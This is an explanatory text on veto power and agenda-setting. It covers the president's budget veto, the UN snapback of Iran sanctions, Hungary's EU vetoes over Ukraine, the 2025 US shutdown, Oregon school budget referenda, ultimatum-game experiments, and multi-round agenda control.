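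To test the model, Kiewiet and McCubbins collected 1,230 annual budget decisions about 43 federal agencies and programmes from fiscal years 1948 to 1979. They could not observe what Congress wanted, so they compared the president's request with the final amount. They inferred that the president wanted less than Congress if Congress gave an agency at least as much as he requested, and that he wanted more than Congress if it gave less.

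They then estimated how closely budgets followed requests in the two situations, measuring requests and budgets relative to the previous year's budget. When the president wanted less than Congress, the coefficient was 1.01, so a request that was 10 percent higher went with a budget about 10 percent higher. When the president wanted more, the coefficient was 0.461, so the same increase went with a budget about 4.5 percent higher. The difference between the coefficients was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

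Congressional politics showed the opposite pattern. When the president wanted to spend more than Congress did, appropriations were about 2 percent higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in the Democrats' share of the House Appropriations Committee, and about 3 percent higher in election years. Neither factor had a clear effect when the president wanted to spend less.

The record of vetoes also supports this. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in this period, none because it spent too little. The nearest exception was a public works bill that gave President Carter less than he had requested, but he objected that it would start dozens of wasteful projects and raise spending in the long run.

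The regression is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Kiewiet and McCubbins sorted the cases by comparing requests with final budgets, then measured the relationship between those same quantities. Sorting the cases this way could produce a difference between the groups even if the veto had no effect. To reduce the problem, they weighted each case by the estimated probability that the president wanted less than Congress. They also replaced actual requests with predicted ones, but the correlation between predicted and actual requests was only about 0.4.

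Their model also implies the 0.461 should have been zero. Presidents evidently had some influence even when a veto would have hurt them. They can appeal to the public and do favours for members of Congress. Because a single bill covers many agencies, a president may also concede on one agency to get more money for another, though Kiewiet and McCubbins thought such trades would be hard to enforce.

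### When the fallback favours the party that blocks

A veto holder needs no right to propose if they already want what happens when no proposal passes. An existing arrangement usually stays in place until the parties vote to change it, but the rules can instead make it lapse unless they vote to continue it, which lets a veto holder end it by blocking that vote. The United Nations Security Council adopted such a rule for Iran in 2015.

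Iran had agreed with six major powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Security Council resolutions of this kind need nine of fifteen votes and fail if any of the five permanent members votes against them. Under the usual default, Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran from new sanctions. Resolution 2231, whose text the United Nations published with its record of the meeting, reversed their position through the following steps:

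1. A state that was party to the agreement could notify the Council that it believed Iran, or another party, was seriously failing to meet its commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member submitted a draft within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions returned automatically at the end of the 30 days, unless the Council decided otherwise.

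A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could now veto the relief, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to preserve it. Vetoing the relief could restore the earlier sanctions, but it could not impose different ones or compel Iran to accept new terms.

Resolution 2231 also reversed a default in Iran's favour. A commission of the parties could recommend that the Council allow certain nuclear-related trade. The recommendation took effect unless, within five working days, the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it, so any permanent member could protect the trade by vetoing that resolution.

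France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025. They had little time left, because the resolution was due to expire on 18 October, and they could not restore the sanctions this way after that. On 19 September, the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. Four members voted for it, nine against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

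The three European governments had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran cooperated with nuclear inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but France said Iran had not taken the concrete steps required. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have returned on 27 September.

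The Europeans got the sanctions but not all the concessions they had asked for. The deadline may have encouraged Iran to sign the inspection agreement. But Israel and the United States had attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, so it had other reasons to negotiate.

Relief had only four supporters, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. But under the usual default, the Europeans could not have brought the sanctions back against Russian and Chinese opposition, even with a majority. When the United States proposed renewing the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions on 17 September 2026, eleven members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

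The sanctions' automatic return, commonly called snapback, also did not settle whether governments would enforce them. Before the return date, Russia's representative insisted that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". In June 2026, Russia and China still denied that the sanctions were in force, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. By September, the Council had not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee, so the committee could not work. Russia and China could not stop the legal fallback from taking effect, but they could obstruct the bodies meant to oversee it.

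### Trading consent for something else

According to Ganghof (2003), the basic idea of veto-player theories is that people with a veto use it against policies that harm their interests. They may also block a policy they would otherwise accept, because others want it enough to offer something in return. This practice is called linkage, because it connects the decision to another issue.

Suppose opening talks with a new member would benefit the other governments by 30 and harm one government by 5. If the talks are the only issue, that government vetoes them. If the others can also give it something that benefits it by 10 and harms them by 8, everyone gains from the trade. The government still cannot rewrite the decision on the talks, but it can make an offer on another issue by saying what it wants in return for its consent.

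Hungary's use of its veto in the European Union is a prominent example. Viktor Orbán's government, in office until 2026, repeatedly blocked decisions on Ukraine while the EU withheld money from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts. On 13 December 2023, the European Commission made about €10.2 billion of this money available. The next day, Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. He continued to block a €50 billion aid package for Ukraine until February 2024.

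The timing suggests a trade but does not prove one. The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had carried out the judicial reforms it required. Orbán also publicly opposed the talks and blocked the aid package after the release, so any bargain did not cover everything the other governments wanted.

The terms became clearer under Péter Magyar, who succeeded Orbán in May 2026. The EU divides membership negotiations into groups of topics called clusters, and all 27 governments must agree to open each one. In June, Hungary and Ukraine agreed on an eleven-point plan to strengthen the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority. *Friends on Ukraine’s Terms?* (Jarábik, 2026) describes the agreement as a compromise. Hungary then let talks begin on subjects such as the rule of law and external relations.

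Hungary kept its veto over the remaining clusters. On 1 September, it blocked preparations for two of them, on the internal market and competitiveness, for the third time. According to Népszava's *Blokkolta a Magyar-kormány Ukrajna EU-csatlakozási folyamatának folytatását* (2026), the government said it would lift the veto once Ukraine made progress on minority rights.

Under the agreement that followed, Ukraine's parliament was to pass a law on minority rights in education on a Monday, and Hungary would agree to open the two clusters on the Tuesday, according to Antena 3's *Ungaria deblochează negocierile Ucrainei în UE și ajută, indirect, și Republica Moldova*. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* that by 27 October Ukraine had changed its rules and Hungary had lifted its vetoes on those clusters, but Hungary still refused to open the last two. Hungary's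 veto in the EU thus helped it obtain a Ukrainian law that it had no right to propose.

The veto's effect is less certain. Ukraine had already promised the legislation in June and was due to pass it by the end of the year, so the veto may only have brought it forward. Ukraine also had its own reasons to act, since EU membership requires countries to protect minorities. Still, Hungary set the condition, and the order of events fits a trade better than in the 2023 case.

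The release of EU money in 2026 is weaker evidence. Governments were expected to release €4.2 billion to Hungary at the same meeting that opened the two clusters, but Antena 3 identifies the education law, not the money, as Hungary's condition for lifting the veto. The EU had frozen the funds over corruption concerns, and the change of government could explain their release without any trade over Ukraine.

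Linkage works best when refusal harms the veto holder little and the others a lot. Hungary could wait while Ukraine lost time. The delay also threatened to hold up Moldova, because several governments did not want to separate the two countries' applications. Digi24's *Ungaria pune din nou frână negocierilor pentru aderarea Ucrainei la UE* notes, however, that Magyar's government also opposes fast-track membership for Ukraine. It may therefore be refusing to open the last two clusters because of its views on membership itself, rather than to get something else.

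### The US government shutdown of 2025

A minority in the US Senate can also block most legislation, because ending debate on a bill usually takes sixty of the hundred votes. The majority party rarely has that many seats, so even when it also controls the House and the presidency, it usually needs some votes from the other party. Tsebelis uses this rule to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important laws passed under unified and divided government.

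In autumn 2025, the Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency but had only 53 senators. They proposed a temporary funding bill that would keep most spending at its existing level. Most Democratic senators refused to support it unless Congress also extended health-insurance subsidies due to expire at the end of the year. Funding lapsed on 1 October, and parts of the government closed for 43 days, longer than in any previous shutdown. Hundreds of thousands of federal employees went without pay, and many people had to wait for food assistance.

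The shutdown ended on 12 November without an extension of the subsidies. Eight senators from the Democratic caucus had joined the Republicans to advance a bill that funded the government until 30 January 2026. The agreement reversed layoffs made during the shutdown and guaranteed employees back pay. It also came with a promise of a Senate vote on the subsidies. In December, a Democratic proposal to extend them failed to get the sixty votes it needed, and the subsidies expired at the end of the year.

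The Democrats were in much the same position as the president who wants 100 when Congress offers 80. They wanted the government to spend more, but refusing the offer led to even less spending. Kiewiet and McCubbins had considered temporary funding bills almost immune to a veto because they were so routine. In 2025, senators blocked the temporary bill itself, so the fallback became the legal default, which was no new funding for much of the government.

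The Democrats could win only if the Republicans found the shutdown worse than paying for the subsidies. But the shutdown also hurt public employees and recipients of food assistance, whom the Democrats wanted to help. Hungary could keep refusing with much less harm to itself. It could also veto alone, whereas the Democrats needed at least 41 senators to keep voting together. Enough of those senators eventually decided that continuing the shutdown was worse than accepting the bill.

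The demand may have failed for reasons other than the harm from the shutdown. The Republicans may have opposed the subsidies so strongly that they would have rejected them under any pressure, or they may have expected from the start that some Democrats would give way. Kiewiet and McCubbins argue that politicians often use vetoes to show the public where they stand. The Democrats may have mainly wanted voters to blame the Republicans for higher insurance costs before the 2026 elections, in which case they could have considered the shutdown worthwhile even without the subsidies.

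## Do proposers gain from a bad fallback in practice?

Romer and Rosenthal tested their model on school districts in Oregon, which set their budgets in much the way it describes. Officials wrote a budget and put it to a vote. If voters rejected it, the district could collect only the property tax that the state constitution allowed without their approval. This amount, called the tax base, came from a system that Oregon set up in 1916. It could grow by up to 6 percent a year without a vote.

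By the 1970s, most tax bases no longer covered the cost of running the schools. Only about 30 districts operated within their tax bases in 1978–79, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures* (1985). A decade later, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year (Education Week, 1989). If voters refused, these districts had little except state aid, and many could not keep their schools open on that.

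This history made Oregon a good place to look for the effect of the fallback. Two districts with similar families and schools could face very different consequences from rejecting a budget, because of taxes and votes many years earlier. If the setter model is right, districts with a worse fallback should end up with larger budgets, whereas budgets that simply matched what the middle voter wanted would not depend on the fallback. The comparison is imperfect because voters could approve a new tax base, and those who cared most about schools were probably more willing to do so.

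### Budgets under the threat of closure

Economists usually estimated the demand for school spending from voters' incomes and from what an extra dollar per student would cost them in tax. In *Median Voters or Budget Maximizers* (1982), Romer and Rosenthal added each district's fallback to such an estimate. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that including the fallback explained spending significantly better. Boards had the greatest advantage where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. But the budgets did not fit the version of the model in which the board knows exactly what voters will accept.

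Ladha and colleagues studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated what each board would propose and how many people would vote for it, allowing for household income, the tax cost of spending and the number of students per family. The average board proposed $957 per student. The threat of closure seemed to take effect once the fallback dropped to about $211 per student. Boards just below this threshold proposed 14.3 percent more than boards just above it. That estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of about 4 to 25 percent.

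Above the threshold, however, a fallback that was 10 percent higher came with a proposal about 1.8 percent higher. The basic model predicts that a higher fallback leads to a smaller proposal whenever the fallback is below the middle voter's ideal point. Romer and Rosenthal had already suggested that the relationship could be positive or negative when a board cannot predict who will vote. The pattern may also have arisen because voters who valued education approved both larger tax bases and larger budgets. The Oregon figures therefore support the claim that boards gained from the threat of closed schools, but not the rule that lowering the fallback by a dollar raises the budget by a dollar.

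The threat depended on what voters believed the fallback was, and they were not always right. Districts received an average of $229 per student in state aid and kept it even when a vote failed, but voters behaved as if they knew of almost none of it. A dollar of aid therefore added a dollar to spending instead of reducing local taxes. If voters had counted the aid, nearly all districts would have been above the threshold, and their boards would have lost the extra 14.3 percent.

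This account of what voters believed is open to doubt. Some schools closed after failed votes despite the aid, so the fear of closure had some basis. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, also found a different pattern in Oregon between 1981 and 1986, when large districts used state aid to replace local property tax almost dollar for dollar.

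The votes themselves suggest that boards asked for nearly as much as they could get. Suppose that voters' ideal budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the fallback is 20. A proposal of 50, which the middle voter likes best, wins 65 percent of the vote. A proposal of 80, the most that can pass, wins only half. In 1971, the typical yes vote was close to half:

| Vote | Districts voting | Districts that passed a budget | Average proposal per student | Typical yes vote |
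|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 111 | 69 | $957 | 53.5% |
| Second | 42 | 25 | $973 | 51.8% |
| Third | 17 | 13 | $949 | 50.8% |

The last four districts passed a budget on the fourth attempt. Ladha and colleagues estimate that if a board asked for $50 too much per student on the first vote, its expected share of the vote fell from 53.5 to 44.6 percent. Most boards came within $50 per student of the amount they were aiming for. A close vote is hard to explain if boards were offering what the middle voter wanted, but it doesn't prove that a board was greedy, since opponents of a tax may be more likely to turn out.

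Most boards that lost a vote cut their request only slightly or not at all. Of the 42 that had to try again, 16 put the same budget to a second vote and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that boards learned from the size of a defeat, although with so few repeated votes they could easily have missed such learning.

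More than half of these second proposals passed anyway. One reason may be that a first defeat prompts people who would suffer if the schools closed to vote. Ladha and colleagues cite the economist Daniel Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then approved the same one. The main difference was that more women with school-age children voted the second time. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose sharply, so some opponents probably changed their minds as closure came nearer.

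Large districts seem to have used the threat more than small ones. Stevens and Mason found that large Oregon districts relied on poor tax bases and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley similarly found that, among 544 New York State districts in 1975–76, large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. Neither study establishes why, but officials in a small district may find it harder to ask their neighbours for more than those neighbours want to pay.

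### Two proposals on one ballot

In 1979, Oregon's legislature tried to prevent school closures by splitting each district's request for money in two. The "A" measure covered a past year's operating tax plus an allowance for growth, and the "B" measure covered anything beyond that. Voters could approve A and refuse B, and in most districts A alone was enough to keep the schools open.

In the setter model, this reform should take away much of the board's advantage. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the middle voter wants 40. If the board makes a single proposal, it can pass 80. If it has to split that into an A measure of 45 and a B measure of 35, the voter approves A and refuses B, because 45 is much closer to 40 than 80 is. The threat of closure helps pass A, but it cannot help B if the voter expects A to pass.

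Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, use Oregon's elections from 1980 to 1983 to test two predictions. If voters understand their choices, more of them should vote against the second proposal than the first. This is because, with single-peaked preferences, anyone who wants both increases also prefers the first one to the fallback, but some people want only the first. And if boards understand the value of limiting voters' choices, a board that is free to make one proposal or two should make only one.

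Total spending is a poor measure of the reform's effect. Property taxes rose by 17.5 percent in 1980 and 20.5 percent in 1981, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office. Under the same law, the state paid part of homeowners' tax bills for A measures and new tax bases, but not for B measures. This made approving a new tax base attractive, and another law required many districts to ask for one. By 1985–86, 171 districts operated within their tax base, so their schools could stay open even if voters refused every further request.

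### The safety net of 1987

Romer and Rosenthal had argued that a guaranteed minimum budget could make most voters better off, but Oregon's voters were slow to accept one. In 1977, they voted by more than two to one against a plan that would have let a district keep its previous operating tax plus 6 percent after two failed votes. They also rejected several plans to give every district an adequate tax base. The Legislative Revenue Office thought many voters feared losing local control or paying much higher taxes. A guaranteed minimum does take away voters' power to force a district to spend less.

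Voters approved a "safety net" in 1987, after another series of closures. According to Corcoran and colleagues in *The twilight of the setter?*, the fallback before the change was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Education Week described the rule as permission to keep the same tax rate, which raises about the same revenue if property values are steady.

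In theory, the safety net should stop boards from gaining more without undoing what they have already gained. Suppose the fallback used to be 0 and the board got 80 from voters who wanted 40. Under the safety net, the next year's fallback is 80. Voters can refuse an increase, but they cannot get a cut, because the board will not propose one. If prices rise by 5 percent, however, 80 buys only what about 76 bought before, so real spending slowly falls.

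Corcoran and colleagues found that the safety net "sharply limited" the board's threat, which is the best evidence from Oregon for the setter model. The earlier studies compared different districts, which may have differed in how much they valued schools. The safety net changed the fallback within the same districts, and boards became less able to win approval for relatively large budgets.

Voters also made use of the new safety net. After a series of failed votes in August 1987, 19 districts relied on it, and another 18 joined them after votes on 15 September, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). Under the old rule, many of these districts would have had to keep holding budget votes or close their schools. By contrast, all 111 districts in the 1971 sample had eventually passed a budget.

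Other things changed besides the fallback, however. More than half the districts had come within their tax bases before 1987, so the safety net mattered less to them. In the years before the reform, a long slump in timber and fishing had made many people less willing to pay for schools. Boards were therefore already finding it harder to pass large budgets, which would tend to hide the effect of the safety net. At the same time, Governor Neil Goldschmidt was pressing for the state to pay a larger share of school costs, and voters who expected this may have seen less reason to approve local taxes.

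The new system did not last long enough for researchers to separate these influences easily. In November 1990, 52 percent of voters approved Measure 5, which limited property taxes, according to The Oregon Encyclopedia. The state took over much of the cost of schools and began to give districts roughly equal amounts per student. Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022) describes this as the effective end of local control over school finance. The change also ended the annual budget votes that had made Oregon so useful for testing the model.

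### Refusing unfair offers

In Oregon, researchers had to estimate what voters wanted, but in a laboratory they know what each person stands to gain from a proposal because they pay people different amounts for different outcomes. Eavey and Miller (1983), in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, used such experiments to test Niskanen's assumption that a bureau with a monopoly over proposals could choose its favourite among all the outcomes the legislature preferred to the status quo.

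In Eavey and Miller's experiments, the proposers' monopoly let them bargain with the voters but not impose the outcome they liked best. If a voter wants 40 and the fallback is 20, Niskanen's bureau would get 60, while a bureau that has to bargain might get only 50. Eavey and Miller concluded that Niskanen was wrong to treat the legislature as passive.

The ultimatum game isolates one reason why voters might resist. The economists Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced it in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide it that way, and if not, neither gets anything. This is a take-it-or-leave-it offer with a fallback of zero, so a responder who cares only about money should accept even a few cents, and the proposer should keep nearly everything.

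People do not play the ultimatum game as the theory predicts. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money, and responders refused 16 percent of offers. Responders refused lower offers more often. For every $10 at stake, a typical proposer earned roughly $5 and a typical responder about $3.50, with the rest lost to refusals. Proposing is still an advantage, but a much smaller one than the theory predicts.

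Some proposers may offer 40 percent because they are generous rather than afraid of a refusal. The dictator game helps to tell these motives apart because the other person has to accept whatever the proposer gives. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011), which also combines many experiments, found that people gave away 28 percent on average. The difference between 28 and 40 percent suggests that the right to refuse is worth something even when using it leaves the responder with nothing. This difference is only a rough measure, since the averages come from different groups of people.

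Responders also care about who is responsible for an unequal offer. In *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (1995), Sally Blount told some responders that a random device would divide the money. These responders were willing to accept less than those whose offer came from someone who stood to gain from it. The source of the offer should not have mattered if responders objected only to having less than the other person, so many who refused seem to have done so to punish a proposer who had treated them badly.

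These refusals may not be mistakes, because a responder may prefer getting nothing to rewarding a greedy proposer. Such resentment narrows the range of offers they accept. Suppose the voter who wants 40 has a fallback of 0. If they cared only about the budget, they would accept anything up to 80. But if they also resent being exploited, they might close the school rather than accept anything above 65, and a board that knows this proposes 65.

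### Vetoes in committees

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, studied groups that had to divide a sum of money. Some groups included a member with a veto. When a proposal failed, the money shrank by 50 percent in "urgent" committees and by 5 percent in the others before the group could try again (Sung 2007, *Dissertation abstract*).

The more money a refusal destroys, the more a proposer has to gain, provided that the others don't refuse out of anger. Suppose that a committee starts with $100 and a member expects a third of whatever is left after a refusal. If half the money disappears, this member should accept anything above about $17. If only 5 percent disappears, the member should hold out for about $32.

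Kagel and colleagues found that a veto substantially increased a proposer's power. Members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one, understandably, because a majority can leave out an ordinary member but not the veto holder. Committees with a veto holder also reached less consensus and took longer to decide, so they lost more of the money to delay.

### When refusing is expensive

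In both Oregon and the laboratory, proposers gained from a bad fallback but usually got less than the basic model predicts. Fairness is a convincing explanation for this shortfall in the ultimatum game, where responders know exactly what they are giving up. In Oregon it is only one possible explanation, because boards also had to guess who would vote and what those voters would accept.

Most responders in ultimatum games give up only a few dollars when they refuse. Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç, Uri Gneezy, Moshe Hoffman and John List tested much larger sums in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011). They ran the game in villages in north-east India with amounts from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest amount was worth about 1,600 hours' pay. People rarely make very low offers, so the researchers worded the instructions to encourage such offers.

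Responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum, and with the largest sums they hardly refused at all. Refusing 20 percent of 20 rupees costs a responder 4 rupees, or about 20 minutes' pay, while refusing 20 percent of 20,000 rupees costs 4,000, or about 320 hours' pay. People may resent both offers equally, but few can afford to give up two months' income out of resentment.

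Even so, Oregon voters sometimes rejected proposals when the consequences were serious. In 1985, voters in Sandy repeatedly rejected their school board's requests for money. The board cut $114,000 from the budget and warned that the schools would close unless voters approved a tax that would cost the average homeowner another $14. The proposal failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later (Los Angeles Times, *Voters Threaten District Closures*, 1985).

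Sandy's voters had several reasons for refusing. Four of the town's six lumber mills had shut, and the mayor said many people could not afford the tax. Others resented a pay rise for teachers. Some parents objected to what the schools taught and said voting against the budget was their only way to be heard. The board responded by scheduling another vote on the same request.

One vote almost never decides an election, so a person can vote no to express anger at the board without much risk of closing the schools. But if enough people do this, the schools close. Voters could also expect another chance to approve the money. In Port Orford, for example, the schools were closed for only nine days that autumn.

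Someone who holds a veto alone is in a different position, because their refusal settles the matter. If there will be no second offer, refusing leaves them with the fallback. The Indian experiment suggests that most people in this position would accept a very unequal offer, but responders who refused in that experiment lost only money they had not had before. Experimenters cannot threaten people with the loss of their home or livelihood, so it is uncertain how often people would refuse an offer because it was unfair when the fallback is that bad.

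## What changes if the proposer can try again?

A school board that loses a budget vote may be able to propose another budget, and one that wins may later ask for more. These situations give the board very different opportunities, because a defeat leaves the fallback unchanged, while a budget that passes may become the fallback for the next vote.

### Trying again after a defeat

In Romer and Rosenthal's 1979 article, the setter can make repeated attempts but does not know who will turn out to vote. As Ladha and colleagues summarise the model, each citizen votes with a fixed probability, whatever is on the ballot, and the fallback stays the same throughout the series. Voters judge each proposal as if no other would follow. Under these assumptions, a setter who wants the largest budget on average plans a series of proposals, each smaller than the last.

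Suppose the fallback is 20, a budget of 60 passes four times in five, and a budget of 80 passes half the time. With only one vote, proposing 60 gives an average budget of 52 and proposing 80 gives 50, so the board does slightly better with 60. With two votes, the board can still propose 60 in the second, so losing the first leaves it with an average of 52 instead of 20. Proposing 80 first then gives an average of 66, while proposing 60 first gives 58.4. The board therefore starts high, hoping that many supporters of the schools turn out, and lowers its proposal if the first one fails.

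This plan depends on voters who don't look ahead. The board in the earlier example cannot tell whether its single voter wants 30 and accepts up to 50, or wants 40 and accepts up to 70. If the voter is short-sighted, the board can propose 70 and then, if that fails, 50, so it always gets the most the voter would accept. But a voter who wants 40 and expects an offer of 50 next will refuse 70. The board then gets 50 from either voter, which it could have had with a single vote. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) extends the setter model to voters who anticipate a second proposal.

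### Building on a success

If each accepted proposal becomes the next fallback, a setter can approach her goal in steps. Majority preferences often run in cycles when policies differ in several respects. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when they do, and voters do not look ahead, the setter can reach any outcome she wants through a chain of majority votes. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that far-sighted voters can prevent much of this. But their setter had to announce all her proposals in advance and keep to the list regardless of how the votes went.

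Ali and colleagues let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, which they call real-time agenda control. Their procedure works as follows:

1. There is an initial fallback and a limited number of rounds.
2. In each round, the setter proposes an alternative to the current fallback, and the voters choose between the two by majority.
3. The winner becomes the fallback for the next round.
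4. The outcome that survives the last round takes effect, and nobody gains or loses anything from the earlier ones.

The setter has no vote, and neither she nor the voters can commit to future decisions. The voters look ahead, so they judge a proposal by the final outcome it will lead to.

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that when the number of outcomes is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter gets her favourite from every initial fallback if and only if the decision is manipulable. In a manipulable decision with n outcomes, she needs at most n − 1 rounds.

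Their example has four outcomes, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and three voters. From best to worst, the rankings are:

- Setter: *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*
- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

Voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *z*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*. The setter likes each of these changes too, so the decision is manipulable. Yet all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

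Suppose the fallback is *z* and there are three rounds. Working backwards from the last round gives the final outcome for every fallback and every number of remaining rounds:

| Rounds left | Fallback *z* | Fallback *y* | Fallback *x* | Fallback *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| 2 | *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| 3 | *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

In the last round, voters compare the proposal with the fallback. If the fallback is *z*, only *y* can pass, because majorities prefer *z* to both *w* and *x*. If the fallback is *y*, only *x* can pass. If it is *x*, the setter can pass *w*.

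With two rounds left and *z* as the fallback, the setter proposes *y*. If the voters accept, the last round will move the outcome from *y* to *x*, and if they refuse, it will move the outcome from *z* to *y*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, so they accept. If the fallback is *y*, the setter proposes *x*. Accepting leads to *w* and refusing leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they accept.

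In the first of the three rounds, the setter again proposes *y*. The table shows that accepting it leads to *w* and refusing it leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote yes, even though *y* is the outcome voter 1 likes least. The same two voters then pass *x* in the second round and *w* in the third.

Every voter ends up with something worse than the original fallback, *z*, even though no one made a mistake. The voters cannot keep *z* by refusing everything, because in the last round the setter would offer *y*, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. Voters 2 and 3 would both do better if they could agree to accept *y* and refuse everything after it. But once *y* is the fallback, the setter can offer *x*, which voter 2 likes even more. Ali and colleagues leave open how much lasting voting blocs would weaken the setter.

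### Why the setter does not need to make promises

The same reasoning works for any number of rounds. For any outcome *p*, let φ(*p*) be the setter's favourite among *p* and the outcomes that a majority prefers to *p*. In the example, φ(*z*) is *y*, φ(*y*) is *x* and φ(*x*) is *w*. Starting from *p*, one round leads to φ(*p*), and *T* rounds lead to φᵀ(*p*), which is φ applied *T* times.

To see why, suppose this is true for *T* − 1 rounds and the setter has one more. She first proposes φ(*p*). If it passes, the remaining *T* − 1 rounds lead to φᵀ(*p*). If it fails, they start from *p* and lead to φᵀ⁻¹(*p*). By the definition of φ, a majority prefers φᵀ(*p*) to φᵀ⁻¹(*p*) unless the two are the same, so the proposal can pass.

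The setter can therefore treat each round as if it were the last and propose the best outcome for her that would pass. She doesn't need to commit to this strategy in advance because she will still want to follow it when each round comes. The voters' foresight does not protect them because rejecting a proposal only leaves the setter with one fewer round.

In this example, the setter would do worse if she had to announce her proposals in advance. If she announced *y*, *x* and *w*, far-sighted voters would accept *y* but refuse *x*, because *w* would then lose to *y* in the last round. In real time, she can respond to that refusal by proposing *x* again, but with an advance list the best outcome she can get is *x*.

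When a decision isn't manipulable, however, being able to commit can help the setter. Suppose majorities prefer *x* to every other outcome, and also prefer *w* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *w*. Starting from *z*, a setter who can't commit gets *x* and can do no better. If she could bind herself to propose *w* and then, if voters refused it, *y*, they would accept *w* because they prefer it to *y*. Without that commitment, they refuse *w* because they know she would then propose *x*.

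### Which decisions are manipulable

A decision about a single budget usually isn't manipulable. Suppose the setter wants 100 and the middle voter wants 40. Once the setter has moved the budget from 20 to 60, she can't raise it further, because a majority opposes anything higher. More generally, when the options lie on a line and the current outcome is between the middle voter's ideal point and the setter's, no change would benefit both the setter and a majority.

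Ali and colleagues find that with three or more separate issues, almost every arrangement of ideal points is manipulable, provided that people judge policies by their distance from their ideal points. If the policy is not yet at the setter's ideal point, small sideways moves barely change its distance from that point. With three issues, these moves lie on a plane, and there is almost always one that a majority likes. The setter can combine it with a smaller step towards her ideal point and keep the majority's support.

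This holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different. A setter who faces a decision on one or two issues can therefore gain by adding another, even if the fallback on that issue is already what she wants. When policies vary continuously, she may need many rounds and may get very close to her ideal point without reaching it.

Money makes the setter's task easier. Suppose she and three voters start with 25 each, any two voters can approve a new division, and voters say yes when they are indifferent. The successive proposals might be:

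| | Setter | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fallback | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| After round 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| After round 2 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each round, the setter takes everything from a voter whose support she does not need. The voters can foresee the outcome, but if they refused the first proposal, she would have two rounds left, which is enough for her to get 75. Two of the three voters would still end up with nothing, so those two have no reason to refuse.

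If *q* of *n* voters must agree, *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up, are enough. Three rounds therefore suffice for any rule that requires at most two thirds of the votes, however many voters there are. Adding money transfers to any decision makes it manipulable under such rules, so Ali and colleagues conclude that the power to hand out local projects and favours can make a setter a dictator. In their model of public projects, she passes every project, including those that cost more than they are worth, and makes the voters pay.

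### What a single veto changes

The result for transfers requires that no single voter can block a proposal. If voter 1 in the last example has a veto, voter 1 keeps the initial 25 but gains nothing more, and the setter can still reach 75 in two rounds.

A veto is worth much more in the example with four outcomes. Suppose a proposal needs the votes of voter 1 and at least one other voter. Voter 1 likes *z* best and will refuse any change, so the outcome is *z* however many rounds there are. The veto also protects the other two voters from *w*.

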